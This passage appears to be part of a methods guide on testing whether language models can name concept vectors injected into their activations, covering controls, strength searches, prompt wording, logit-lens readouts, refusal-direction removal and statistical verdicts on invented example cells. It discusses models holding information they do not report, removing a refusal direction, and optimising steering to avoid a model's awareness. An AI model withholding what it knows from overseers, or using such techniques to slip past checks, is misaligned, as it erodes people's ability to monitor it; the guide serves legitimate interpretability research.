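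They then injected the same vector on 500 questions where "entailment" was correct. The model's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because it now answered "contradiction" on 298 of them. The vector had mostly made that label more likely, without improving the model's reasoning. Unrelated trivia would not have revealed this, because "contradiction" is never a plausible answer to a history question.

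The exact size of the drop doesn't apply to concept injection, because the paper's vector came from successes and failures that differed mainly in the label, which made it especially likely to favour one label. The paper's account of weaker injections is also inconsistent. According to the text, no strength repaired the contradictions without harming the other answers, but the table shows perfect accuracy at several lower strengths. The method still applies directly, because a known-answer question with the same options can reveal that an injection makes the model favour "programming" or the digit 3, which an arithmetic question can't.

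Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked a wide range of control questions, all with yes-or-no answers. These controls show that the model still knew, for example, that penguins don't live at the North Pole, but they don't test whether it could pick the right item from a shuffled list of nine after the same injection. Testing this would help explain why so many of its answers were "programming" and "truth".

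#### Choosing the questions

As in the naming test, each concept on the list should be the right answer equally often. Questions whose answer is the injected concept should be scored separately, because the vector alone may produce the right answer. With the bread vector active, the model may get "Which of these is a food?" right just because the vector promotes "bread", even if it can no longer answer anything else.

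If the naming list includes "none", some of the questions should have "none" as their answer, such as "Which of the nine concepts is a planet?" when none of them is. This shows whether the model can still use that option correctly or picks it whenever it is unsure.

Some of the questions should be difficult. A very easy question may have such a large logit gap that accuracy stays high even when the injection removes a third of it. The same disruption would affect a weak trace of the injected concept much more. The tester can choose questions that the uninjected model gets right with probabilities from about 40% to 99%, so that a drop in accuracy on the harder ones gives an earlier warning.

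The tester can set a strict requirement by asking 16 easy questions for each of the eight concepts other than the injected one, 128 in all. By the sample sizes given earlier, two errors or fewer would show that the error rate is below 5%. This is much stricter than requiring 75% on six questions, and it takes very little compute because each answer is a single digit.

For prefilled naming, the equivalent check is a question whose answer appears in the message. The tester can include a word such as "lantern", ask which word the message contains, and begin the reply with "Yes, I can see the word. The word is". If the model continues with "lantern" while the silk vector is active, it can still complete this kind of sentence correctly. If it continues with "apple", the prefill is producing the answer, and the naming score in that cell is uninformative.

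### What each failure looks like

Overall accuracy doesn't show how a model fails. Yuan and Vlachos recommend plotting how often the model gives each answer before and after the injection. If the list is shuffled for each trial, this takes two plots, one by digit and one by concept. In the plot by concept, a model that always answers "3" will seem to choose evenly, because a different concept is third each time. Only the plot by digit shows that its answers no longer depend on the list.

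| Failure on known-answer questions | What the tester sees | What it does to the identification score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same digit | One tall bar by digit, an even spread by concept | Stays near chance, whatever the model could report |
| Always the same concept | One tall bar by concept, an even spread by digit | 100% for that concept and 0% for the others |
| Near-uniform choice | Every option has a similar probability on each trial | Falls to about chance |
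| Broken format | Words or loops instead of a digit; the digits' total probability drops | Depends on how the tester scores invalid answers |
| Empty output | No text, or an immediate end to the reply | Zero over all trials, and undefined over valid responses if every reply is empty |

The second row includes the case where the model answers "bread" to every question while the bread vector is active, even when asked which of the concepts is an animal. Its identification score will be perfect, although the known-answer questions show that it would have said "bread" whatever the tester asked. This doesn't affect a claim that the concept is covert, since identification is high, but it would undermine a claim that the model recognised the injection.

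A healthy model with no information about the injection may well spread its probability almost evenly across the options in the naming question, but it will still answer the known questions confidently. If its probabilities are nearly even on both kinds of question, the tester can't tell whether the model lacked the information or had lost the ability to use the list.

Format problems and empty replies are easier to spot, and the rules for classifying and counting them are the same as in the naming test. If the model writes fluent stories in a cell but can't return a digit, a different answer format may fix the problem. If the stories are incoherent too, the injection is too strong.

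### Finding the highest tolerable strength

The useful injection strengths are high enough to have an effect but too low to break the model. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggests that this range could narrow and eventually disappear as models get better at recovering from weak injections. In one of its tests, Gemma 3 models were given an "owl" vector and asked what type of bird a caracara is (the right answer is a falcon). A single question like this can't show both where the effect begins and where the model breaks, because a wrong answer could come from the owl vector's influence or from general damage. The tester needs separate questions to measure the effect and the model's competence.

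The LessWrong tool has a good way to find the upper edge. It tries a ladder of strengths at each layer and notes the highest one that passes the gates and the lowest one that fails. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between them. Suppose a model passes when the injected vector is 0.2 times as long as the activation and fails at 0.4:

| Strength tested | Result | Highest tolerable strength lies between |
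|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Pass | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| 0.35 | Fail | 0.3 and 0.35 |
| 0.325 | Pass | 0.325 and 0.35 |

Each test halves the range, so three tests reduce it from 0.2 to 0.025. The ladder of strengths should start at zero and rise until the model fails. If the model passes at every strength, the tester hasn't found the upper edge and should go higher. The Qwen3-32B search may have needed higher strengths for this reason.

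The halving method depends on each verdict being right. If a damaged model passes by luck, the search moves up and never returns to the lower strengths. Such errors are common with small question sets, so the tester should use more questions near the strength where the model starts to fail, including known-answer questions in the naming format. The tester should then check the chosen strength on a second set of questions. If the model fails, the tester moves down one step and tries again with new questions. Wu, Arora and colleagues similarly choose the best strength on half of their prompts and report results from the other half.

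The tester has to repeat the search for every concept and layer, because vectors differ in length and in what they disrupt. The tool then tests each maximum and several fractions of it, since the strongest tolerable injection may not have the clearest effect, and a weaker one may do less harm to the model's ability to answer.

For some concepts, there may be no injection strength that changes the model's writing without damaging its answers. The tester should report these cases as untestable and leave them out of any count of covert concepts. Scoring them as 0% identification would include cases in which the model had no fair chance to name the concept.

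## Checking whether the model holds an answer it does not give

Suppose a bread vector fills a model's stories with bread, and the model still answers questions with known answers correctly, but it almost never names the concept when asked. Information about bread may never reach the part of the process that produces the answer. Or it may reach that part but not appear in the answer, because the model tends to deny having thoughts or because the question doesn't suit what the model can report. Several checks help separate these cases, and it makes sense to run the easiest ones first.

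### Positive controls

A positive control is a trial on which the tester has good reason to expect a correct answer. If the model fails it, a low score on the real trials is weak evidence about the concept.

The easiest control is to put the answer in the text. The tester keeps the bread injection on, adds a sentence to the message saying that the thought on this trial is about bread, and asks the usual question. If the model still replies that it has no thoughts, the question triggers a stock denial. If it still says "apple", the prefill or the injection stops it from using the message. The score on these trials also shows the highest score the test can reach. A model that scores 60% fails to give the right word 40% of the time even when the message states it.

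The next control injects a concept that the model names easily, at the same layer and strength. A concept that the model often picks without injection makes a poor control, even if it has the highest score. In the nine-concept list from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, "love" would be a better choice than "programming", because the model almost never picked "love" unless the researchers injected it.

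The control that takes the most work is a copy of the model trained to name injected concepts. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained two such copies of Gemma3-27B by adding a small set of new weights. They used vectors for 300 nouns in training and kept 50 other nouns for the final test. They injected the vectors weakly (strength 1, at layer 42) and only into the prompt, not the answer.

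| Version of Gemma3-27B | Detection | False alarms | Names the injected concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, told to answer briefly | 37.2% | 75.4% | 0% |
| Trained on detection only | 100% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Trained on detection and naming | 100% | 0% | 84.6% |

The last row shows that even a weak injection that stops before the answer can leave enough information for a model to name the concept. The ordinary model's score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the vectors carried no information about the concept. Some of the misses were close, such as "perspicuity" for "perception". In the middle row, a model that detected every injection still named almost none of the concepts, so a control trained on detection alone can't serve as a positive control for naming.

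Thompson and colleagues recalculated the concept vectors as the model's weights changed, so the trained copy and the ordinary model didn't receive exactly the same vectors. To learn whether a particular bread vector is informative, a tester should inject that same vector into the trained copy. Training can also teach a model to say "yes" to everything under injection. Copies with fewer added weights wrongly said "yes" to unrelated questions more often, so the trained copy should get the same control questions as the original model.

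| Control that fails | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Concept stated in the text | The question, the answer format, the judge or the injection itself is blocking correct answers |
| Easy concept | The layer, strength or timing may be wrong, or the model may be unable to name any injected concept |
| Trained model | The vectors may carry too little information, or the training may have been too short |

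The claim that bread is covert requires evidence that the test can detect identification when it exists. A failed easy-concept control leaves the claim without that evidence but doesn't refute it. Passing the control at layer 37 doesn't cover a bread injection at layer 20, so the tester needs to repeat the control in each cell that the claim relies on.

### Priming the answer

Lederman and Mahowald's experiment with the scripted reply falls somewhere between a positive control and a hint. They replaced the model's "Ok." with the concept word, so an unexplained "Bread." appeared before the question. They wanted to see whether detection and identification would improve together.

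With the hint, identification improved more than detection at every layer in both models. In Llama-3.1-405B at layer 40, detection rose from 28.7% to 36.5% and correct identification from 8.1% to 17.4%. Of the injections it reported, the model named the right concept in about 28% without the hint and about 48% with it. Qwen3-235B's largest gains were 11.4 percentage points in detection and 17.7 in identification. At layer 85, its detection fell from 3.6% to 1.6%.

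The result fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and identification are separate, since a visible word is a much better clue to what the researchers injected than to whether they injected anything. The 48% matters more for judging a low naming score, because even with the right word in the conversation, Llama failed to give it in about half of the injections it reported. No instruction linked the word to the injection, so this isn't a pure test of willingness to answer, but it suggests that open naming can miss a lot.

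A tester who uses priming should add trials where the scripted word doesn't match the injected concept, such as "Bread." in the script with a music vector injected. If the model answers "bread" as often on those trials as when a bread vector is injected, it is just repeating the script. If it answers "bread" mainly when the injection matches, the vector is contributing to the answer but was too weak to produce the name without priming.

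### Changing the question

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the injection with six background conditions to make 24 prompts. One description was accurate, one wrongly described the injection as fine-tuning of the model's weights by the researchers, one was a vague reference to making a concept "more salient", and one used poetic language about echoes. The background was either empty or one of five texts of similar length, including an explanation of how a model might access its earlier states, a piece about gardening, and meaningless Latin filler.

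Adding the explanatory document to the accurate description raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, as described earlier, with few extra false alarms. This gain doesn't carry over to every model. The next table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the "yes" rate on injected trials and the "no" rate on clean ones. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Accurate description alone | With the explanatory document |
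|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama did worse with the document because its false alarm rate rose to 97%. A tester who looked only at injected trials would have seen many "yes" answers and might have concluded that the document helped. Every new wording therefore needs its own clean trials.

The document may also not work by explaining anything. With the vague description, the Latin filler gave the best accuracy of all 24 prompts (84%, compared with 68% for no document). With the accurate description, the filler hardly helped. The false story about fine-tuned weights worked about as well as the true one, so the model doesn't seem to have detected what the researchers had done to it. It makes sense to try several quite different wordings, because the reasons one works are not well understood.

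Identification has to be measured separately from detection here too. With the accurate description, the explanatory document raised the mutual information between injected and chosen concepts from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. The highest value, 1.66 bits, came from the poetic description with a text about the history of introspection in psychology. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that detection was at chance in that condition, so choosing a prompt by its detection score would have missed the best prompt for identification.

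When "death" was injected, its probability was 5.9% with the accurate description and the explanatory document, which looks like a failure, but 89% with the poetic prompt. The vectors and the layer from which the researchers read the answer were the same, so the model held the information in both cases, but only the poetic prompt brought it out. "Bread" and "cats" stayed near zero with both prompts, so they are better candidates for a covert concept than "death", although the injection may have left too weak a trace after it was removed.

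A tester who tries many wordings has to correct for the number tried before claiming that some wording brings out the answer. With 24 independent tests and a 5% error rate for each, the chance that at least one passes by luck is $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or 71%. No correction is needed to show that identification stays within the margin on every wording, because all of the tests have to pass.

### Reading the intermediate layers

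A tester with access to the activations can look for an answer before the model gives one. The usual method, called the logit lens, takes the activation at an intermediate layer and converts it into word probabilities as if that layer were the last:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W$ contains the direction for each word. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method requires no training, which is an advantage because a trained probe may learn to extract information that the model never uses.

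Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts at layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer model. No sign of detection appeared until about layer 48. Between layers 58 and 62, the probability of "yes" approached 100% on injected trials, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about which concept they had injected rose and fell in a similar way, peaking at layers 61 and 62. Both larger models also lost the signal near their final layers.

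Lederman and Mahowald found something similar for detection, in trials where the model had clearly answered "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on clean trials, before the late layers suppressed it. The injection lowered the ratio on ordinary questions whose answer is "no", so this wasn't a general push toward "yes". But even a thousandfold rise can leave the ratio small. If it starts at one in a million, it ends at one in a thousand, and "no" is still overwhelmingly likely at that layer.

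The reason the signal fades is unknown. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may discourage claims of unusual abilities, that such claims may be rare in the pretraining text, or that the model may answer "no" by default when a question is unfamiliar, but they tested none of these explanations. The final layers might also lower confidence in all answers, which a tester can check by asking questions with known answers and reading the model's responses at the same layers.

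Reading out which concept was injected takes more care than reading out whether one was injected. An active bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so the tester may only be reading back the injection. The nine-concept test avoids this by stopping the injection early and shuffling the digits. It also helps to choose the layer on separate trials, because the best of 64 layers will look better than it is on the trials used to pick it, and to score shuffled labels at the chosen layer as a baseline.

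### Removing the tendency to refuse

Chat models learn to refuse some requests, and earlier research found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls this behaviour. If $\hat r$ is that direction scaled to length 1, a tester can remove it from an activation by subtracting the part that lies along it:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests whether the same learned behaviour makes Gemma3-27B deny injections. The researchers injected concepts at strength 2 for this comparison because stronger injections made the altered model incoherent.

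| Gemma3-27B, strength 2 | Ordinary | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| False alarms | 0% | 7.3% |
| Detection with correct naming | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Share of detections with the right name | 43% | 38% |

The last row, the ratio of the two rates above it, barely changed, so removing the refusal direction made the model report far more injections without making it any better at naming the ones it reported. Still, the model now gave the right name on about one trial in four instead of one in twenty. The new false alarms can't explain that increase, because a model that wrongly claims an injection would have to guess the word, and the researchers used 500 concepts.

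This is good evidence that the ordinary model answers "no" on many trials where the information needed to name the concept correctly is present. It isn't conclusive, because the altered model may reach its answer differently. Macar and colleagues found that the features that normally promote "no" still did so in the altered model, but some features that signal an injection were less closely related to detection. They suggest that removing the direction may enable mechanisms that the original model doesn't use.

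They also trained a single vector, added permanently at layer 29, to make the model report injections accurately. On 100 concepts held out of training, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 54.7, with no false alarms. When a prefill had already committed the model to reporting an injection, correct naming rose by only 21.9 points, which suggests that much of the 54.7-point gain came from greater readiness to report. A tester can get part of that benefit from a prefill alone, with almost no effort.

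Thompson and colleagues found in pilot tests that an ordinary model detected fewer injections when it had to reply with a single word, and they suggest that it may say "yes" mainly as an opening to talk about the injected concept. Macar and colleagues used prompts that removed this incentive, either by letting the model discuss any concept after saying "no" or by penalising any mention of a concept. The models still detected injections at a moderate rate, with no false alarms. This incentive may therefore explain some reports, but probably not most of them in the models they tested.

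### Scores below the floor

A model with no information about the injected concept should score near the floor, with some random variation. A score well below the floor is evidence that the model has such information, because it can't consistently avoid the right answer unless something about the injection distinguishes that answer from the wrong ones.

Suppose a list has ten concepts, the tester injects each of them equally often, and the model gets at most one of 50 trials right. A model that guesses would do this with a probability of

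$$0.9^{50} + 50 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{49} = 0.034$$

Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning in symptom validity testing, which Loren Pankratz and other psychologists developed in the 1970s for people who reported a loss of hearing or memory that doctors couldn't explain. In a typical version, a person who reports severe memory loss sees 50 pictures, then has to pick each one out from a pair. Someone with no memory of the pictures would get about 25 right by guessing, and would score 18 or lower only 3.2% of the time. A score that low suggests that the person recognised some of the pictures and deliberately chose the wrong ones. The test misses most people who exaggerate, because few of them choose enough wrong pictures to score that low. A score at chance is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and in an injection test it is equally weak evidence that the model has no information.

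A score below chance also suggests an intention to deceive when the subject is a person, but not when it is a language model. Training that discourages claims about injected thoughts could lower the right option's probability, and so could some accidental property of the vector. The tester can check for the second cause by asking a question whose known answer is the injected concept. If the concept is bread and the model also avoids "bread" when asked which option is a food, the vector is suppressing that option regardless of the question.

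Two options are better than ten for detecting avoidance, whereas the earlier advice was to use more options to detect partial knowledge. Suppose the model has information on 30% of trials, avoids the right answer on all of those, and guesses on the rest. It would score 35% with two options, which is 15 points below chance, and 7% with ten options, which is only 3 points below chance.

| Options | Expected score | Score that counts as below the floor in 50 trials | Chance of getting such a score |
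|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 18 or fewer | 62% |
| 10 | 7% | 0 or 1 | 13% |

A ten-option test needs at least 29 trials before even a score of zero is significantly below chance at the 5% level. A tester who suspects avoidance should therefore run a separate set of trials with only two options each.

The calculation depends on the right floor, which is the score to expect if the model isn't avoiding the correct answer. If the model always picks "none" when that is an option, or gives answers the tester can't read, it will score zero without avoiding anything. For a single concept, the floor is how often the model picks it when the tester injects something else. For "bread" in the nine-concept test, that was only 0.2%, so the tester would have to inject "bread" in about 1,500 trials, with the model never picking it, to show avoidance.

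A probability of 0.034 is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the tester would also have treated an unusually high score as a finding, the limit should be 2.5% at each end, and 0.034 exceeds that limit. In a search over 40 cells, between one and two would reach 0.034 by chance. The remedy is again to run a fresh set of trials in the chosen cell.

Open naming usually can't reveal avoidance, because a model with no information about the injected concept already names it very rarely. If such a model says "silk" once in 1,000 trials on average, it will score 0 of 50 about 95% of the time, the same score as a model that has the information but never says "silk". Avoidance is easy to see when the injected concept is the model's default answer, for example if the model says "apple" on most trials when the tester injects other concepts but rarely when the tester injects apple.

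### Whether a readable trace counts as knowledge

Several of these checks show that the model still contains information about the concept. They don't answer Lederman and Mahowald's earlier objection that such traces can persist without the model recognising them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the objection and claim only "intervention reporting", meaning that the model's answers depend on which concept the researchers injected, not that the model monitors its own states. Under their most informative prompt, the model detected injections no better than chance. This supports the distinction, because the model could favour the right concept without reporting an injection.

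In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials with an injection, so a correct "yes" could mean only that the model detected something odd. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this objection by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the word. A model that can tell when someone has altered its activations should not report an injection on these trials.

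Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought on 48.5% of them, compared with 10.9% of real injections and none of the clean trials. The researchers also gave models a third option, which was to report a manipulated prompt. These are Llama-3.1-70B's answers with one of the two wordings the researchers tried.

| What the researchers did | Model reports nothing | Reports an injection | Reports a manipulated prompt |
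|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

On injected trials, the model was almost as likely to attribute the interference to the prompt as to the injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that its reports reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. That is the simplest reading, but the model may also have a slight ability to tell the two causes apart. When it reported interference, it called it an injection 52% of the time on injected trials and 38% of the time on manipulated prompts. Some of this difference may arise because the researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the most accurate answers.

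For Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model represents anything about its own state. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector became unusually long would detect many injections without doing so. They also say they don't know whether the signal in their model would separate injections from manipulated prompts.

The experiment measures detection, so its result doesn't directly apply to naming. A model could name a concept correctly without being able to tell where it came from. A claim that a concept is covert depends on whether the model can turn the trace into the right answer, by introspection or otherwise. A probe is the weakest evidence of this, because it can succeed even when the model doesn't use the information, as Rubin and colleagues' probe did in networks with untrained weights. A logit-lens readout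 of a shuffled list is better evidence because it uses the model's own way of producing words, but the last layers may still change the answer. If the model itself gives the correct answer when asked a different question, that is the clearest sign that the original test missed something.

A model may learn to name an injected concept without being able to answer other questions about it. Thompson and colleagues took the copy of Gemma they had trained to name concepts and asked it whether an injected concept was living or nonliving, telling it not to give the name. It answered "Popes" for "popes" and "living" for the other five concepts, including "concrete" and "spears". When they injected "champions" and asked for the opposite of the concept, it said "champions". This is only a pilot, with six concepts per question.

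## Reaching a verdict: a worked analysis

The checks in the earlier sections can support different verdicts. For instance, a cell may have a very low naming score but so many garbled replies that the score means little. The tester therefore needs to apply the checks in a fixed order, with thresholds chosen before seeing the data.

### The order of the checks

The thresholds below are examples. "Limits" are the two ends of a two-sided 95% confidence interval, and "points" are percentage points.

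| Step | Requirement | Verdict if the cell fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Valid responses | At least 95% in both arms | Broken if step 2 fails too; otherwise undecided, and the answer format needs fixing |
| 2. Competence | At least 90% on known-answer questions in the naming format | Broken |
| 3. Effect on behaviour | The concept appears in more stories than without injection, with a lower limit above 10 points | Inert if the upper limit is below 10 points; otherwise undecided |
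| 4. Positive control | The model names an easy concept on at least half of the trials | Undecided |
| 5. Identification | Upper limit less than 5 points above the floor | Identified if the lower limit is more than 5 points above the floor; otherwise undecided |
| 6. Other question formats | Upper limit less than 5 points above each format's own floor | Withheld if the lower limit is more than 5 points above that floor; otherwise undecided |

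A cell that passes all six steps is still only a covert candidate, because a question nobody has tried might bring out the answer. If step 5 is undecided, the tester should run step 6 anyway, because a clear success in another format rules out a covert concept whatever the naming score.

The first four steps come before the naming score because most faults in an injection test lower that score. Drug regulators have the same problem with trials meant to show that two treatments work equally well. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) points out that two drugs also look alike if neither works, and that errors such as patients skipping doses make real differences harder to see. The FDA therefore asks for evidence that the trial could have detected a difference, and the positive control is meant to provide that evidence here.

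The tester must also choose the method for calculating the interval in advance. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires both this and a preset margin. It also calls for two-sided 95% intervals, which limit the risk of wrongly passing a treatment to 2.5%. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the more common research convention, a 90% interval with a 5% risk. The worked example uses the stricter 95% interval.

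### Five invented cells

The five cells below are invented. Their null arm has no correct names in 300 trials, and the margin is 5 points. Effects are the share of 100 short stories that contain the concept, with and without injection. Competence is the score on 200 known-answer questions. Where a value is not given, the cell passed that check.

| Cell | Named | 95% interval | Other results | Verdict |
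|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 300 | 0.2% to 2.9% | 98% valid; competence 96%; effect 48% against 2% | Covert candidate |
| B | 2 of 300 | 0.1% to 2.4% | 99% valid; effect 3% against 2% | Inert |
| C | 1 of 300 | 0.01% to 1.8% | 31% valid; competence 38% | Broken |
| D | 0 of 30 | 0% to 11.6% | Effect 40% against 2% | Undecided |
| E | 4 of 300 | 0.4% to 3.4% | 96 of 300 correct on a ten-option list | Withheld |

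These are Clopper–Pearson intervals, calculated for now as if every trial were independent. A naming rate can't exceed the floor by more than the rate itself, so the tester can safely compare each upper limit directly with the margin.

C is the least informative of the five cells, although it would be the best evidence for a covert concept if judged by naming score alone, because its upper limit is the lowest. D has the lowest score but the highest upper limit.

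#### Cell A: covert candidate

Cell A passes the first three steps easily. The injection raises the share of stories containing the concept by between 35 and 56 percentage points, by Newcombe's method. The model also names the easy concept in the positive control. At step 5, the upper limit of 2.9% is well inside the margin.

For step 6, suppose the model picks the right concept from a ten-option list on 30 of 300 trials, which is the 10% expected from guessing. The upper limit is about 14%, or 4 points above that floor, so A passes. Even a model that only guesses would fail this step about three times in ten, because its score would often be slightly above 10% by luck. Running more list trials would make such failures less common.

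Six of A's 300 replies (2%) were invalid, and how they are counted could change the verdict. If all six were blank and the tester didn't know why, the worst case would be counting all six as correct. That would give nine correct names in 300, with an upper limit of 5.6%, and A would miss the margin. But if a person reads the six replies and finds readable text on other subjects, with no mention of the injected concept, it is reasonable to count them as wrong.

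#### Cell B: inert

The naming score in B is as low as in A, but the injection hardly changes the stories. The difference is 1 point, with an interval from −4.4 to +6.6, which excludes an effect of 10 points or more.

A verdict of "inert" means that the effect is negligible, so it also requires an upper limit on the effect's size. With only 20 stories in each set, a similar result would not have ruled out a large effect, and the verdict would have been undecided. The "inert" verdict applies only to the layer and strength tested.

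#### Cell C: broken

Only 93 of the 300 replies in C are valid. Excluding the invalid replies gives one correct name in 93, with an upper limit of 5.8%. Counting them all as correct would give a rate of 69%. The tester doesn't have to choose between these figures, because the model also gets most of the known-answer questions wrong. The cell is therefore broken, and its naming score is not evidence for or against introspection.

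#### Cell D: undecided

D differs from A mainly in the number of trials. The injection clearly affects the stories and the model never names the concept, but 30 trials are too few to exclude a rate above the margin. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, suggests reporting how far a result without any hits shifts the odds between two hypotheses. For a naming rate of 5% against a rate of zero, D gives

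$$\left(\frac{1-0.05}{1-0}\right)^{30} = 0.21$$

The odds in favour of the 5% rate therefore fall to about a fifth of what they were. With 300 trials and no hits, they would fall by a factor of almost five million.

A test needs at least 72 trials to pass step 5, and with exactly 72 it passes only if there are no hits. The tester should plan a new set of at least that size, and preferably 300, rather than add trials to the original 30 until the limit falls below 5%.

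The wording of the result also matters. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, warns that researchers are especially likely to put a favourable spin on inconclusive results from such trials. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends giving the interval and saying that it includes values that could matter in practice. For D, the tester could write that the model named the concept on none of 30 trials and that the 95% interval, 0% to 11.6%, includes rates above the margin.

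A single combined score would hide this difference between A and D. *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, the LessWrong post with the silk and garlic results, ranks cells by effect minus identification rate. A scores 47 and D scores 40 on that measure, so they look similar.

#### Cell E: withheld

When asked an open question, the model in E names the concept about as rarely as in A. On a ten-option list, however, it is right on 32% of trials, with an interval from about 27% to 38%. Even the lower limit is 17 points above the 10% floor. A model that identified the concept on about a quarter of trials and picked at random on the rest would be expected to get the same score.

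The model therefore has information that its answer to the open question omits, and calling the concept covert would be wrong. Step 5 alone would not have separated E from A.

### Correcting cell A for repeated concepts

The interval for A assumes 300 independent trials. Suppose that they were really 60 concepts with five trials each, and that all three correct names came from one concept, which the model named on three of its five trials. The standard estimate of the intraclass correlation $\rho$, from an analysis of variance, is then exactly 0.5. The design effect and the effective sample size are

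$$\text{deff} = 1 + (5-1)\times 0.5 = 3 \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{300}{3} = 100$$

A rate of 1% in 100 effective trials is one hit, which gives an upper limit of 5.4%. This exceeds the margin for A at step 5, so the verdict on A changes from covert candidate to undecided.

This is a close call, and other reasonable methods would give a different answer. A 90% interval would have an upper limit of 4.7%, which is inside the margin. Kaur also notes that the Clopper–Pearson formula assumes a whole number of independent trials, so applying it to an effective sample size is an approximation. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each concept has its own naming rate and $\rho$ determines how much those rates vary. Bowyer and colleagues found that, of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian version of this model had the right coverage for clustered questions.

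With $\rho$ fixed at 0.5, a beta-binomial calculation gives A an upper limit of about 4.8%, but with $\rho$ at 0.6 the limit is back above 5%. Three hits are too few to estimate $\rho$ that precisely. If they had come from three different concepts, the estimate would have been about zero, and the published results for Gemma-3-27B implied a value of about 0.73. "Undecided" is therefore a fair description of the evidence as well as the result of the chosen method. Switching to another method after seeing the 5.4% would let the tester choose the verdict.

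Resampling by concept wouldn't settle the matter. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers this method, but in A only one of the 60 concepts has any hits. About 36% of the resampled sets would leave that concept out and score zero, and the resulting interval of 0% to 3% would pass comfortably, but only because the other 59 concepts have no hits to resample.

The better solution is to test more concepts. Running more trials on the same 60 would hardly help, because with $\rho$ at 0.5 the effective sample size cannot exceed 60/0.5, or 120. Ten trials per concept would raise it only from 100 to 109.

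Suppose the tester instead uses 200 concepts with five trials each, and the naming rate stays at 1%. That gives ten hits in 1,000 trials, equivalent to 3.3 hits in 333 effective trials. Rounding the hits up to four gives an upper limit of about 3%. A would then easily pass step 5, and if it still passed the other steps, it would again be a covert candidate.

The same correction affects E less. Its list score becomes 32 of 100, and the lower limit of 23% is still 13 points above the floor, so the verdict remains "withheld".

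### How the margin changes the verdicts

A stricter or looser margin would change the verdicts for some cells. The next table applies three margins to steps 5 and 6 and leaves the other thresholds unchanged.

| Cell | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, treated as 300 independent trials | Undecided | Covert candidate | Covert candidate |
| A, corrected for 60 concepts | Undecided | Undecided | Covert candidate |
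| A, with 200 concepts | Undecided | Covert candidate | Covert candidate |
| B | Inert | Inert | Inert |
| C | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| D | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| E | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

Only the verdict on A depends on the margin. B and C fail before the margin is applied, and E's list score is too high under any of the three margins. D stays undecided even with a 10-point margin because its upper limit is 11.6%. With a 90% interval, the limit would be 9.5% and D would become a covert candidate based on just 30 trials, which is another reason to choose the interval in advance.

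A margin of 2 points supports a stronger claim but needs a much larger test. At a naming rate of 1%, A would need about 800 independent trials to bring its upper limit below 2%. With the ten-option list, a model that only guesses would need roughly 2,000 trials to have an 80% chance of passing. A margin of 10 points makes the test easy to pass but shows less, since a model that names 8% of the concepts could count as unable to name them. *Conditional equivalence testing* describes the same trade-off, in which too wide a margin makes the claim meaningless and too narrow a margin makes it very hard to establish.

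*Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this choice can matter. It examines 15 null results from a project that repeated published experiments in cancer biology. The project counted a null result as replicated if neither the original nor the repeat was statistically significant, and 11 of the 15 met that standard. Only four passed when Pawel and colleagues required both studies to exclude effects larger than 0.74 standard deviations, a generous margin given that researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large. For 11 to pass, the margin would have had to exceed 2 standard deviations.

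Pawel and colleagues recommend setting the margin in a registered plan before the study, and they also report how their results change across margins. An injection tester should do both, basing the main verdict on the planned margin and including a table like the one above for readers who prefer a different margin.

The margin should depend on what the claim is for, not on how many trials the tester can run. According to the EMA, when a feasible trial can't exclude a difference that matters, researchers should say so instead of picking a margin they can achieve. Widening the margin to 12 points would make D a covert candidate without providing any new evidence about the model. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking how small a difference could be and still support the theory. If a tester wants to claim that people can't learn about an injection by asking the model, even a 5% success rate may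 be too high, because people could ask many times. A wider margin could be acceptable for a claim that the model usually fails to name the concept.

The verdict on B also depends on the threshold for the effect on behaviour. If the tester had set it at 5 points instead of 10, the upper limit of 6.6 points would no longer rule out a relevant effect, and B would be undecided.

### What a report must state

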